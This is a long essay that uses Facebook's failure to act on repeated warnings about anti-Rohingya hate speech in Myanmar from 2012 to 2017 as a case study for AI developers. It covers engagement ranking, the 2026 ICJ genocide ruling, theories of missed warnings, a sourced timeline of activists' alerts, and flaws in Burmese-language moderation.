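# How organizations miss warnings that their deployed optimizers are causing harm: Facebook in Myanmar and its lessons for AI developers

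## Facebook's ranking system, Myanmar, and why warnings get missed

Facebook reached Myanmar in 2011 and within a few years became the main way people there used the internet. Starting in 2012, activists and researchers warned the company that its platform was spreading hatred of Muslims, especially the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. In August 2017, Myanmar's military attacked Rohingya villages and drove more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh. Facebook did not admit until 2018 that it had been too slow to act.

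Companies in many industries miss warnings, but Facebook had an unusual problem that AI developers now share. When a reader in Mandalay saw a particular rumour, software had selected it, not an employee. The software made millions of such selections a day, and staff in California mostly learned what it had selected when somebody complained.

### How ranking by engagement works

A deployed optimizer is a system in public use that automatically chooses what to show or say to raise a measured score, such as clicks or user approval. Facebook's ranking system, which decides which posts, groups and videos each user sees and in what order, is one example. A chatbot trained on users' thumbs-up ratings is another. In both, the score stands in for something harder to measure. A company can count clicks by the second but has no comparable count of readers who have become more willing to see their neighbours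 driven out, so the score omits that effect unless somebody finds a way to include it.

Facebook's score rested largely on engagement: measured user reactions such as likes, comments, shares and viewing time. In simplified form, a system of this kind estimates how likely a given user is to react to each available post, gives each type of reaction a weight, and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{comment}}\,P(\text{comment}) + w_{\text{share}}\,P(\text{share})$$

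It then puts the highest-scoring posts at the top of that user's feed. The real systems used far more inputs but worked on the same principle.

In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the ruling of the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, on a lawsuit by Rohingya refugees, Judge Ryan Nelson gives the example of a user who writes two posts. The first is a recipe for a traditional Rohingya fish curry, and the second is a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy to harm Buddhists. To see how ranking might treat them, take some invented numbers and suppose a like counts for 1, a comment for 5 and a share for 10. If 6% of viewers like the recipe, 1% comment and 0.5% share it, the recipe scores 0.16. If 4% like the rumour, 5% comment and 3% share it, the rumour scores 0.59 and ranks well above the recipe, even though fewer people like it. A comment from someone furious at the lie adds as much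 to the score as a comment from someone who believes it.

The higher-ranked post then reaches more people, whose reactions can raise it further. Its author sees the notifications and has a reason to write another rumour instead of another recipe. Nelson took this account from the refugees' complaint, since judges deciding whether to dismiss a case assume that its plausible allegations are true. The example therefore explains a mechanism but is not evidence of what people in Myanmar saw, and researchers still disagree about how much the ranking system added to the violence.

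According to the ruling, the refugees allege that Facebook's software promoted whatever provoked people in every country, and that in Myanmar this was often hatred of the Rohingya. They do not allege that Facebook built the software to favour attacks on the Rohingya. An engineer could have read all the code without finding the problem, so warnings from people who read Burmese and followed local politics mattered. Such people could have found it in an afternoon but were unlikely to work at Facebook.

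### Myanmar goes online

Until 2011 a military government ran Myanmar's telephone network as a state monopoly and censored the press. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reported that 1.1% of people in the country used the internet in 2012. A SIM card could cost hundreds of dollars. The government then licensed two foreign operators, Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar, and from 2014 a SIM card sold for about $1.50. People who had never owned a computer bought smartphones. By 2018 Facebook had between 18 and 20 million users in Myanmar, more than a third of the population.

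According to the complaint that the Ninth Circuit considered, Facebook arranged with telecommunications firms to pre-load its app on phones sold in Myanmar. Facebook became the country's main source of news, and a UN fact-finding mission wrote in 2018 that for most users there, Facebook was the internet.

The refugees' lawyers go further and argue that people in Myanmar lacked the experience to judge what they read online. Put that way, the claim is rather condescending, and Nelson restates it with some scepticism. The argument needs only the narrower claim that a reader who doubted a rumour on Facebook had few other places to check it. Newspapers had been free of advance censorship only since 2012, and few other news sites had a large audience.

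### The Rohingya and the campaign of August 2017

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority from Rakhine State, on the western coast of Myanmar, where the majority are Buddhist and ethnically Burman. Successive governments have treated them as illegal immigrants from Bangladesh, and a 1982 citizenship law left most of them stateless. Officials also restricted their movement, their marriages and how many children they could have. In 2012, fighting between Buddhists and Muslims in Rakhine drove about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya, into camps inside the country.

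Ma Ba Tha, usually translated as the Association for the Protection of Race and Religion, was one of the two groups that did most to spread the idea that Muslims threatened the nation. It was a movement of nationalist Buddhist monks and lay supporters that took shape in 2013. It campaigned successfully for laws restricting religious conversion and marriage between Buddhist women and men of other faiths. Its best-known preacher, the monk Wirathu, had a large following on Facebook.

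The other group was the military, the Tatmadaw. It had ruled directly for most of the period since 1962. Even after a civilian government took office in 2016, it kept a quarter of the seats in parliament and control of the police and the borders. Min Aung Hlaing commanded it from 2011, and civilian ministers could not give him orders, which affected whom Facebook could have turned to in Myanmar.

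On 25 August 2017, the Arakan Rohingya Salvation Army, a Rohingya insurgent group, attacked about thirty police posts and an army base. The military responded with what it called clearance operations. Soldiers, often joined by armed civilians, shot people in their villages, raped women and girls, and burned houses, in some cases with families inside. About 1.2 million Rohingya refugees now live in Bangladesh, including those who fled before 2017.

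### The genocide judgment of November 2026

In 2019 The Gambia, acting for the 57 states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, brought a case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. On 19 November 2026, in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, its first such finding against any state. The judges put the number of Rohingya killed by Myanmar's forces at about 10,000, according to ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026). They rejected the defence that the army had been conducting a legitimate operation against insurgents.

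Journalist Patrick deHahn (2026) reports in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people* that the judges found three of the acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births. The judges did not find enough evidence for a fourth act that The Gambia had alleged, deliberately inflicting conditions of life meant to destroy the group.

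The court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely and voluntarily, to investigate and where warranted prosecute those suspected of genocidal acts, to pass laws giving full effect to the convention, and to pay compensation. A later phase of the case will settle the amount. Myanmar has two years to report on what it has done, according to *ICJ* by the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), a UN body that collects evidence of crimes there. The judgment binds Myanmar, but if Myanmar refuses to comply, the court can only report the refusal to the UN Security Council. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026) quotes the government as expressing "great disappointment" at the ruling.

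The International Court of Justice considered hate speech as evidence of intent. To find genocide, judges must conclude that the state meant to destroy a group in whole or in part, and if they infer this from conduct, it must be the only reasonable inference. The court considered evidence including the selective burning of Rohingya villages, sexual violence and the targeting of children. It treated hate speech as part of the general background, along with discriminatory laws, earlier military operations and forced displacement. In a passage that deHahn quotes, the judges said that Myanmar's conduct had portrayed the Rohingya "both as subhuman and as a violent threat" and so contributed to a climate in which a group could become a target for destruction. LiveLaw's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) goes further than the quoted passage, reporting that the court held that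 discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts themselves.

The judgment presents Facebook as a platform the military used to communicate. Its review of the facts devotes sixteen paragraphs to hate speech, half of them under the heading "Facebook military network". At the hearings in January 2026, Jessica Jones, a lawyer for The Gambia, pointed to a Facebook video from August 2017 in which, according to Jones, a soldier clearly encouraged genocidal violence. Johnson (2026) reported the argument for the UN's news service in *Myanmar's Rohingya people called 'Muslim dogs' before attacks, ICJ hears*. The IIMM had also given both sides nine analytical reports, including one on anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook. It says the judges gave considerable weight to six of its reports, but doesn't say whether the Facebook report was among them.

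The judgment settles how grave the harm was that people had been warning about, but not the company's own responsibility. Only states can be parties before the court, so Meta, as Facebook has called itself since October 2021, was not on trial. The use of hate speech to prove what the generals intended also does not show whether ranking carried their posts further than they would otherwise have gone.

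### Detecting, escalating and acting

A warning has to get through three steps before it does any good. First, somebody has to detect the harm and recognise that the system is causing or spreading it. For a threat written in Burmese, that might take a user report, which is a complaint made through the platform's reporting tool, and a reviewer who can read it. Then somebody has to escalate the warning, which means passing it to someone with the authority to act on it. Finally, that person has to act by removing the posts, hiring reviewers, changing the ranking, or switching a feature off.

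A failure at any of these steps looks the same from outside, because nothing changes, but the remedies have little in common. Hiring people who read Burmese will help a company that cannot see the harm, but not one whose executives have read the warning and decided that growth comes first. The steps can also overlap. When an activist emails a company with screenshots and translations, the activist has detected the harm, but the employee who opens the email still has to judge whether a stranger in Yangon is right. The sociologist Barry Turner thought many disasters began at this point of judgement.

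Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which drew on 84 official British accident reports, argued that disasters have an incubation period, often lasting years, in which danger signs accumulate but nobody puts them together. One case was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school and nearby houses in 1966, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. Turner found the same pattern in other cases: people outside the organization saw the hazard and complained, and the organization dismissed them because it assumed it understood its own business better. That assumption is dangerous because it is usually correct. The Coal Board knew more about mining than the villagers did, but less about what was happening on the hill above the school.

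Warnings from insiders can fail too, even when the organization takes them seriously. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in those joints as early as 1981. They investigated, judged the risk acceptable, and recorded the decision through the proper channels. The shuttle flew and returned safely, and when worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a result that would once have stopped a launch gradually becomes the standard for the next one. Most of the people involved were following the rules, so looking for rule-breakers would have missed the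 cause. A company that lives with a backlog of unread complaints for years can come to accept it in much the same way.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, was more forgiving of those who miss warnings. *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) examines why the United States failed to foresee Japan's attack of December 1941 even though its codebreakers were reading Japanese diplomatic messages. Wohlstetter concluded that the useful signals were hidden by noise, a mass of other reports that pointed to other places and dangers. In late November, Washington warned the army's commander in Hawaii that hostilities were possible. The commander took this to mean mainly sabotage by local residents, so he had the aircraft parked close together where guards could watch them more easily, which also made them easier for Japanese bombers to hit.

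Wohlstetter also saw that the messages pointing to an attack are easier to pick out once it has happened. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this effect by giving people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who had been told a particular outcome rated it as more likely than people who hadn't been told did, even when Fischhoff asked them to answer as if they did not know.

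Any history that starts from a massacre and works backwards has this problem, and it also has a selection problem. Turner read reports on accidents that had happened, and inquiries seldom examine warnings that came to nothing. Facebook was receiving complaints from all over the world, many of them mistaken or self-interested, and it would be unfair to judge its staff as if only the accurate ones had reached them. It is fairer to ask what warnings a particular person at the company had received by a particular date: how specific they were, who sent them, how much work it would have taken to check them, and how often they had been repeated. An executive can plausibly overlook one alarming email among many complaints, but that explanation becomes less plausible when different people bring the same warning year after year.

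## The warnings Facebook received from 2012 to early 2017

Htaike Htaike Aung of the Myanmar ICT for Development Organization (MIDO) first warned Facebook in November 2012, at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN conference, in Baku, Azerbaijan. She told the company's director of global public policy that hate speech was spreading on the platform in Myanmar. In October 2013, at the next forum, in Bali, she told several of the company's policy executives the same thing. The Myanmar Internet Project's *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis* (2022), a chronology by activists who took part in many of these events, adds that MIDO followed up by email to ask how to get Facebook to review dangerous posts and how to raise an emergency, and that nobody answered.

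A busy executive would deserve little blame for forgetting the conversations, since Myanmar had only a few hundred thousand Facebook users in 2012 and a remark at a conference is easy to forget. The unanswered emails are harder to excuse, because they contained a practical question that somebody could have answered in a paragraph, and activists were still asking it in 2017.

### Referrals and a translated form

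In November 2013 Aela Callan, an Australian journalist on a fellowship at Stanford University, met Elliot Schrage, Facebook's vice president of communications and public policy, at the company's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. Callan was studying the hate speech and false reports that had spread online during the violence of 2012, and the two discussed hate speech and fake accounts in Myanmar. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), an investigation by Steve Stecklow, describes the emails that followed. Schrage put Callan in touch with internet.org, Facebook's project to bring developing countries online, and with two officials, one of whom worked with civil society groups on hate speech. Callan said that Schrage had not connected her to "anyone inside Facebook who could deal with the actual problem".

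Internet.org's purpose was to get more people online in countries like Myanmar, so it was not an obvious place to send someone worried about what people there were reading. Callan later said in WIRED's *How Facebook's Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar* (2018) that the company had seemed more excited about connecting the country than worried about hate speech, which appeared to be a "low priority".

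Callan went back in early March 2014 and took Htaike Htaike Aung along. They met Facebook's "compassion team", whose main concern at the time was bullying. That month Susan Benesch, a Harvard academic who ran the Dangerous Speech Project, arranged a call on which Matt Schissler, a researcher living in Yangon, described dehumanizing language, doctored photographs and false rumours to six Facebook employees. In April the compassion team held an online meeting with MIDO, Callan, Benesch and Schissler and offered to translate Facebook's tool for reporting posts into Burmese. The activists spent months helping with the translation, although the company had almost nobody who could read the resulting reports.

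The offer made sense for a team that worked on bullying, which usually involves one user mistreating another and is usually handled by making it easier to complain. But the activists told Facebook that organized groups with a political programme were running a campaign. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, staff replied that people in Myanmar lacked digital literacy or were not reporting enough posts. The company had accepted that there was a problem but misdiagnosed it. Outsiders find that harder to correct than indifference, because the staff they deal with are being helpful.

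Facebook also set up a private group on its own platform where activists, researchers and employees could discuss hate speech, and activists began using it to report emergencies. Schissler says that between March and December 2014 he and others gave the company specific examples, including a page in Burmese called "We will genocide all of the Muslims and feed them to the dogs", which Facebook removed.

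The group's messages, which Reuters reviewed, show that Facebook could be slow to handle less spectacular cases. A post with a photograph of an aid worker in Rakhine State called him "a traitor to the nation", and users had shared it 229 times. When a member of the group reported it as harassment, Facebook replied that the photo did not break its rules. The activists complained repeatedly for six weeks before an employee explained that the member had reported the photo, while the insult was in the text above it. Facebook eventually took the post down. The activists needed weeks of complaints even with a clear-cut case and a direct line to employees, so an ordinary user in Rakhine would have had little chance.

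### The Mandalay riot of July 2014

The rumour behind the riot in Mandalay, Myanmar's second-largest city, began on a blog, which accused the Muslim owner of the Sun Teashop of raping a Buddhist employee. The monk Wirathu shared it on Facebook and, according to Amnesty International, added that "all Burmans must be ready". On the evening of 2 July 2014 a crowd of hundreds gathered around the teashop. Police fired rubber bullets but could not disperse it, and men with machetes and sticks were soon riding through the city on motorbikes. Over several days rioters killed two men, one Muslim and one Buddhist, and injured about twenty people. A woman later admitted that somebody had paid her to make the false accusation, and a court sentenced her and four others to 21 years in prison.

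Officials in the capital wanted Facebook to stop the rumour, but the company had no office in Myanmar and they did not know whom to call. Zaw Htay, a senior official in President Thein Sein's office, called Chris Tun, who ran Deloitte's operations in the country and had worked in the United States. Tun told WIRED that he tried late into the night to reach Facebook's American staff but failed. The president's office then blocked Facebook in Mandalay. When Tun woke up, he had five or six emails from Facebook officials asking why people could not reach the site.

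Activists had a similar experience. *An Ugly Truth* (2021), by the *New York Times* reporters Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, reports that NGO workers posted warnings in the private group in the days before the riot and heard nothing. When Schissler contacted Facebook about the block, he got an immediate reply. The most likely explanation is that Facebook measured traffic constantly and could see within minutes when a city's traffic disappeared. It had no comparable measure of whether a rumour was getting people hurt, so it depended on somebody in Mandalay to report the harm and somebody in California to read the messages.

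Zaw Htay believes the block stopped the clashes, but police had also imposed a curfew, so the effect of the block alone is uncertain. The block did get the company's attention. Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy director for the Asia-Pacific region, flew in from Sydney and sat on a hastily arranged panel in Yangon on 20 July. She promised to speed up the Burmese translation of the Community Standards, Facebook's published rules on what users may post. The translation appeared 14 months later, in September 2015.

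Tun told Reuters that Facebook had also invited government officials to email it about false news and promised to remove pages once it had verified the complaints. When the officials began sending cases, they found that the company could not handle Burmese text. "We had to translate it into English for them," Tun said.

Derek Mitchell, the US ambassador from 2012 to 2016, said in Devex's *As hate speech spread in Myanmar* that he had made dealing with the rumours a priority and had asked to see Facebook, but "couldn't get a meeting".

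### The same night in "Careless People"

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat who became a director of global public policy at Facebook, gives an inside account of the riot in her memoir *Careless People* (2025), which the Irish Times recounts in *False Facebook reports about alleged rape sparked fatal Myanmar riots* (2025). By her account, an email told her that Myanmar's government wanted Facebook to remove the posts because mobs were attacking Muslim shops and people were dying. The moderation team in Dublin was reluctant to remove them. The employee handling the case thought the posts did not break the rules but could not be sure, because she could find nobody who spoke Burmese and Google Translate did not cover the language.

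A more senior official then looked for a contractor in Dublin who could read Burmese. Five hours passed before word came that the contractor was at a restaurant and would go home, where he should have a computer within fifteen minutes. Two hours later, it turned out that he did not have his work laptop. Wynn-Williams says she eventually found people at headquarters in California who could remove the posts once the senior official sent them the links. The government unblocked Facebook four minutes later, at 4.30 a.m. Myanmar time.

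Wynn-Williams's account and Tun's fit together if the seven hours she describes fell after the block, when Facebook was trying to get back online. Tun describes a company nobody could reach, but in Wynn-Williams's account Facebook had received the message and could not read the post. She also says the Dublin team leaned towards leaving the posts up before anybody had translated them. A post that nobody can read will stay up if the policy is to remove only posts found to break the rules.

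According to Pixel Envy's *Meta's Poor Prebuttal to "Careless People"*, a detailed comparison of the book with Meta's response, Wynn-Williams writes that in the following years many people in Myanmar used unofficial Facebook apps with no way to report a post. She also says she spent more than a year trying to persuade management to hire someone to work on Myanmar policy, and that Joel Kaplan, a senior policy executive, turned the idea down in early 2017. If that is right, at least one warning reached someone with the authority to act, who decided not to. Human Rights Myanmar's *Facebook whistleblower alleges "careless" management failed Myanmar* argues that such claims, if true, would point to negligence by senior managers and not merely to slowness.

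Wynn-Williams is the only source for the refusal. *Careless People* has no citations, and former colleague Katie Harbath complained that it seldom gives other people credit. Meta says it fired Wynn-Williams in 2017 for poor performance, and told CNN that the book mixed "out-of-date" claims with "false accusations about our executives". She implies that the company fired her for reporting sexual harassment. Semafor's *Meta braces for ex-Facebook employee's tell-all book* (2025) was the first to report on a rebuttal that Meta circulated before publication. In it, Meta did not dispute the facts about Myanmar. It said that they had been public since 2018 and that it had already admitted to being "too slow to act".

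Meta then obtained a preliminary arbitration order that bars Wynn-Williams from promoting the book or disparaging the company. She sued in June 2026, and Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* reports that in August she asked a federal judge in California to throw out the order. Meta replied that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted $780,000. The order makes it harder for one of the few insiders who have spoken publicly about Myanmar to answer questions about her account.

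### The talks of 2015

Schissler travelled to Menlo Park in March 2015 and gave more than a dozen employees a talk about Facebook and violence against Muslims. He said hate speech on the platform was already getting people killed. At lunch afterwards, an employee asked whether he thought Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and he said it could. No account of these events records what the company did as a result.

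Five weeks later Facebook's board asked shareholders to vote against a proposal for a human rights impact assessment and a published human rights policy. The board's statement of 24 April 2015, quoted in Amnesty International's *Submission to the Securities and Exchange Commission* (2025), said that the company already followed "strong and specific standards" to protect users' data and let people express themselves. Amnesty and its partners treat this as evidence that the company misled investors. That requires the directors, or whoever drafted the statement, to have known what Schissler had said in a seminar the month before, and there is no sign that they did. The episode does show that the board opposed an assessment that would have been one way for Schissler's warning to reach it.

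David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, spoke at Facebook's headquarters in May. He had founded Phandeeyar, a hub in Yangon where programmers and civil society groups worked together. In January 2015 the hub had brought together more than a hundred civil society leaders and about two dozen technologists for three days to discuss hate speech. Madden gave his talk, which Garlick had organized, in a theatre, and other staff watched by video. Madden believed some of them were from the security and policy team in London. He showed them a doctored picture of Aung San Suu Kyi, the Buddhist leader of the opposition, wearing a Muslim headscarf, and explained that in Myanmar it was meant to suggest that she sided with Muslims.

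In the PBS Frontline interview *David Madden* (2018), Madden says he told the audience that Facebook risked becoming in Myanmar "what radios were in Rwanda". In 1994, radio broadcasts urged Rwandans to kill their Tutsi neighbours and helped killers find them. Madden did not use the word genocide, but thought the comparison made his meaning obvious. Garlick emailed him soon afterwards to say that colleagues had shared and debated his remarks and taken them very seriously.

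Madden also made a technical point that was probably more useful to the engineers than the comparison with Rwanda. Facebook relied on users to report bad posts, but many people in Myanmar had old versions of the app without the latest reporting tools, or could not understand the tools they had. They therefore sent few reports, and anyone in California who judged the problem by counting reports would conclude that Myanmar, like any other place where reporting worked poorly, was fairly quiet.

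Facebook did not publish its Community Standards in Burmese until September 2015, when a company representative travelled to Myanmar for the launch. According to Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), several local groups complained at a meeting with her that the company was not enforcing the standards.

Some things did improve. In 2015 a few civil society groups began flagging dangerous posts directly to Facebook staff, often to Garlick, who could send them to the reviewers who decide whether a post breaks the rules. Facebook also supported a digital sticker campaign against hate speech. Many people had expected the general election that November to turn violent, but it was largely peaceful. The Myanmar Internet Project thinks Facebook then relaxed because it had a reporting tool, local partners and translated rules, and seemed to believe it had done its duty.

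### The product launches of 2016

Facebook expanded in Myanmar in the first half of 2016. In February it met media and marketing companies in Yangon to promote Instant Articles, which let publishers run articles inside Facebook and earn money from the advertising, and it launched the programme in April. The state operator, Myanma Posts and Telecommunications, then began offering two Facebook services, in May according to the activists and in June according to WIRED. Free Basics gave people access to Facebook and a selection of other services without data charges, and Facebook Flex was a version of the site with free text but paid images and video.

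The activists say that Facebook neither briefed nor consulted them about the risks of Free Basics and Flex, and they know of no human rights assessment. According to *An Ugly Truth*, which Kissane cites in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II*, nobody at the company had the job of assessing a country's politics as its people came online, or of checking that there were enough reviewers who knew its languages. This may explain the lack of consultation and assessment. An employee who worked on the expansion could not remember anyone asking Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, or his deputy Sheryl Sandberg whether safeguards were in place.

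Facebook's users in Myanmar rose from 7.3 million in 2015 to 11 million in 2016 and 15 million in 2017, according to figures compiled by Reuters. Cheap SIM cards were already bringing millions of people online, and Telenor had made Facebook free of data charges on its own initiative, so the 2016 launches don't account for all of this growth. Madden describes most of it as organic. Many people benefited, including farmers who could now check city prices before selling to a broker. The launches show how quickly the company could act in Myanmar when it decided to. Within about four months of its meeting in Yangon, it had two commercial programmes running there, one of them with a state telephone company, whereas it had taken 14 months to translate a page of rules.

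Another warning came in February 2016, when C4ADS, a research group in Washington, published a study of 100 Facebook accounts belonging to monks, politicians, officials, activists and ordinary people. The study found a "campaign of hate speech that actively dehumanizes Muslims". That October, Rohingya insurgents attacked border posts, and the army responded with a first round of clearance operations that destroyed at least 1,500 homes and drove more than 69,000 people into Bangladesh.

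Activists spent that autumn sending Facebook dangerous posts by email, Messenger, WhatsApp and Skype. The company usually acted only on the copy they had sent, though the activists had explained that people in Myanmar tended to copy and paste posts instead of sharing them. Messages sent in the evening, when most trouble started, often waited until staff in Australia woke up. In November a local digital rights activist gave a visiting Facebook representative what Amnesty calls a "stark warning" that the company could contribute to mass violence. The representative visited Myanmar at least three times that year.

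### The meeting of January 2017

By the end of 2016, the activists wanted a proper answer and asked for a meeting at Facebook's headquarters. In January 2017, a colleague of Madden's attended the meeting in Menlo Park, while Madden and Victoire Rio, who also worked on social media's effects in Myanmar, joined remotely.

Madden repeated the comparison with Rwandan radio. This time he also said that people were misusing the platform deliberately and systematically, and that Facebook's system for finding and removing dangerous posts did not work. He could point to a case from the year before, when posts accused a Muslim journalist of belonging to a terrorist group, showed his face and urged people to kill him. Users shared one of the posts more than 5,000 times before Facebook removed it.

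The group asked Facebook to force old apps to update, so that everyone had working reporting tools, and to assign engineers to make those tools usable in Myanmar. It also asked for a better emergency procedure than waiting for a handful of volunteers, and for staff who understood the country's politics. The activists wanted to know how the company reviewed Burmese posts and how many people did the work, which it had refused to tell them.

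According to Madden, Facebook's staff replied that they would have to look into it and come back with something substantive. "It never came," he told Frontline. Facebook did try to filter posts with lists of slurs in early 2017, according to the activists, but ran into difficulties. About two weeks after the meeting, a gunman killed Ko Ni, a Muslim lawyer who advised Aung San Suu Kyi, outside Yangon airport. A Facebook post praising the killer as a hero spread widely within hours.

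### What rests on documents and what rests on memory

Most of what we know about these meetings comes from the people who gave the warnings, most of whom spoke after August 2017. The table shows which parts have better support.

| Date | Messenger | Recipient | Message | Facebook's response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2012, Oct 2013 | Htaike Htaike Aung | Policy executives in Baku and Bali | Hate speech is spreading in Myanmar | No reply to emails | Activists' recollection |
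| Nov 2013 | Aela Callan | Elliot Schrage | Hate speech and fake accounts | Referral to internet.org and two officials | Emails show the referral; Callan recalls the conversation |
| Mar–Apr 2014 | Callan, Htaike Htaike Aung, Schissler, Benesch | Compassion team and other staff | Dehumanizing posts, doctored photos, rumours | Translated reporting tool; private group | Participants' recollection; group messages for the aid worker's case |
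| Jul 2014 | Government, through Chris Tun | Facebook staff in the US | A false rumour is feeding a riot | Contact only after the block; then a visit and promises | Recollections of Tun, Zaw Htay and Wynn-Williams; public panel |
| Mar 2015 | Matt Schissler | More than a dozen employees | Posts are getting people killed; genocide is possible | None recorded | Schissler's recollection |
| May 2015 | David Madden | Staff at headquarters and by video | Facebook could become Myanmar's Rwandan radio | Email saying staff took it seriously | Madden's recollection, including of the email |
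| Sep 2015 | Local civil society groups | Visiting representative | Facebook is not enforcing its rules | None recorded | Activists' later briefing to Amnesty |
| Apr–Jun 2016 | *No warning: product launches* | | | Instant Articles, Free Basics and Flex go live | Public launches |
| Nov 2016 | Local digital rights activist | Visiting representative | Risk of mass violence | None recorded | Interview with Victoire Rio in 2022 |
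| Jan 2017 | Madden, Rio and a colleague | Staff at headquarters | The removal system does not work; list of remedies | Promise of a substantive answer | Recollections of several participants |

The documents show that the contacts took place and, in a few cases, how the company dealt with them. They record much less about the exact wording of the warnings, which may have become stronger in later accounts. In 2018, Callan told two news organizations that she had raised hate speech and fake pages with Schrage. The activists' 2022 chronology says she warned him of "genocide". She may well have used the word, and the reporters may have left it out, but hindsight of the kind Fischhoff measured can also change how people remember a warning.

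Amnesty's submission quotes Madden as saying that Schrage "wasn't that interested in the hate speech problem" because Myanmar looked like a great opportunity for growth. In the original interview, Madden first says that he was not at the meeting and is giving his understanding of it. Amnesty omits this caveat and prints the rest in bold. Madden's claim is hearsay, so Callan's own, milder description is better evidence.

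The Rwanda comparison has firmer support, though no recording or slide from the talk has been published. Madden gave consistent accounts of it to WIRED, Frontline and Amnesty over four years, and Facebook did not contradict him. Garlick, who had organized the talk, conceded to WIRED in 2018 that Facebook had been "too slow" to respond to civil society groups, and she did not say that they had failed to warn the company.

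### Could Facebook have told these warnings from the others?

Facebook's defenders can reasonably argue that the danger is clearer now than it was then. In 2018 the company had 2.2 billion users and, according to Reuters, received millions of user reports a week. Many countries have hateful monks, priests or politicians, and very few of those countries have a genocide. The violence many people had feared around the 2015 election did not happen. The warnings also did not describe very precisely what eventually happened. Activists mostly feared mobs stirred up by rumours, as in Mandalay, whereas in 2017 the army led the killing.

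Some people also worried, reasonably, about censorship. Myanmar's rulers had cut off the internet during protests in 2007, and WIRED reports that some of the scepticism about Facebook's dangers came from fear that the government would use hate speech as an excuse to block sites it disliked. The July 2014 request to delete posts came from the office of a retired general, so an employee had good reason to hesitate before complying.

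These arguments excuse Facebook's behaviour in 2012 and much of 2013, but they explain less and less of what it did after that. Facebook receives millions of user reports, but few researchers fly to California to ask for a meeting, and by early 2015 several had done so about the same small market. They brought screenshots, translations and the names of specific pages. One reliable Burmese reader could have checked their claims in a few days, and for the page about feeding Muslims to dogs, translating the title would have been enough. After July 2014, nobody at Facebook who followed Myanmar could regard the central claim, that a false post might lead to deaths, as speculative. It had happened in Mandalay, and one of the company's own executives had travelled to Myanmar to deal with the consequences.

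The hindsight defence is weakest for Garlick, given what she knew, but she may also have done the most. She visited after the riot, belonged to the private group, arranged Madden's talk and passed on what he said. By January 2017 she had been hearing versions of the same warning for two and a half years. But she was a policy director in Sydney, and Facebook needed more reviewers to read Burmese posts quickly and engineers to find copies or fix the reporting tools. Madden makes the same point. He says it was good to have policy and safety staff involved, but Facebook was driven by its products and the problem needed a "product solution". None of the activists' accounts places Zuckerberg at their meetings with Facebook.

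If an executive with a budget had been listening, they could have justified hiring more reviewers who read Burmese without believing the activists. By November 2015 Facebook still had only four, for more than seven million users. Hiring another twenty would have cost a company of its size almost nothing, so it would have been worthwhile even if someone there had thought in May that Madden had only a one in ten chance of being right. The new reviewers would have been useful even if no massacre ever came, since people were already receiving death threats. The vaguer warnings justified the same hiring, because Facebook needed people who could read the posts and remove them quickly whether the danger came from mobs or from soldiers.

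The hindsight objection could still hold if activists from twenty other countries were visiting Menlo Park with equally specific and persistent warnings, and most of their fears came to nothing. Myanmar would then have stood out no more than the rest. According to the Myanmar Internet Project, however, the compassion team was using Myanmar as a case study, and executives heard about it as a prime example of dangerous speech. Settling this would require the company's own records of who had warned it about what. When Amnesty asked in May 2022 what Facebook had done after the government blocked it in Mandalay, Meta replied that it had made significant investments in response to the events of 2017, but that it could not discuss earlier years because of "litigation proceedings in relation to related matters".

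## How Facebook reviewed posts in Burmese

Until 2018, Facebook learned about dangerous posts in Burmese mainly when people complained about them. In *Hard Questions* (June 2017), Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president of public policy, explained that software could not yet judge hate speech reliably, so the company depended on users to report it and reviewers to read the reports. That same month, Victoire Rio told a Facebook delegation visiting Myanmar that the reporting system there did not work, as she later recalled to Amnesty International.

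### Filing a complaint

By 2015, Facebook had a reporting menu in Burmese, but a user in Myanmar who wanted to report a post calling his neighbour a terrorist and urging people to deal with him might not have been able to read it. Sara Su wrote in *Update on Myanmar* (2018) that over 90% of phones in the country used Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese text. Those phones garbled any button or help page that Facebook had written in Unicode, the international standard. Facebook also offered its menus in Zawgyi, but users had to find the setting.

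If he enlarged the photograph and reported the post from there, Facebook sent only the photograph for review, even though the menu option said "report the post". The reviewer therefore saw a smiling man and no threat. The aid worker in Rakhine whose case took activists six weeks ran into the same fault. According to *Facebook and the Rohingya Crisis*, activists first asked Facebook in 2014 why it was mishandling such reports, and the company did not fix the fault until mid-2020. The activists estimate that it spoiled hundreds of thousands of reports worldwide. They don't explain how they reached that number, but the fault was not specific to Burmese and could have affected anyone who reported a post from that screen.

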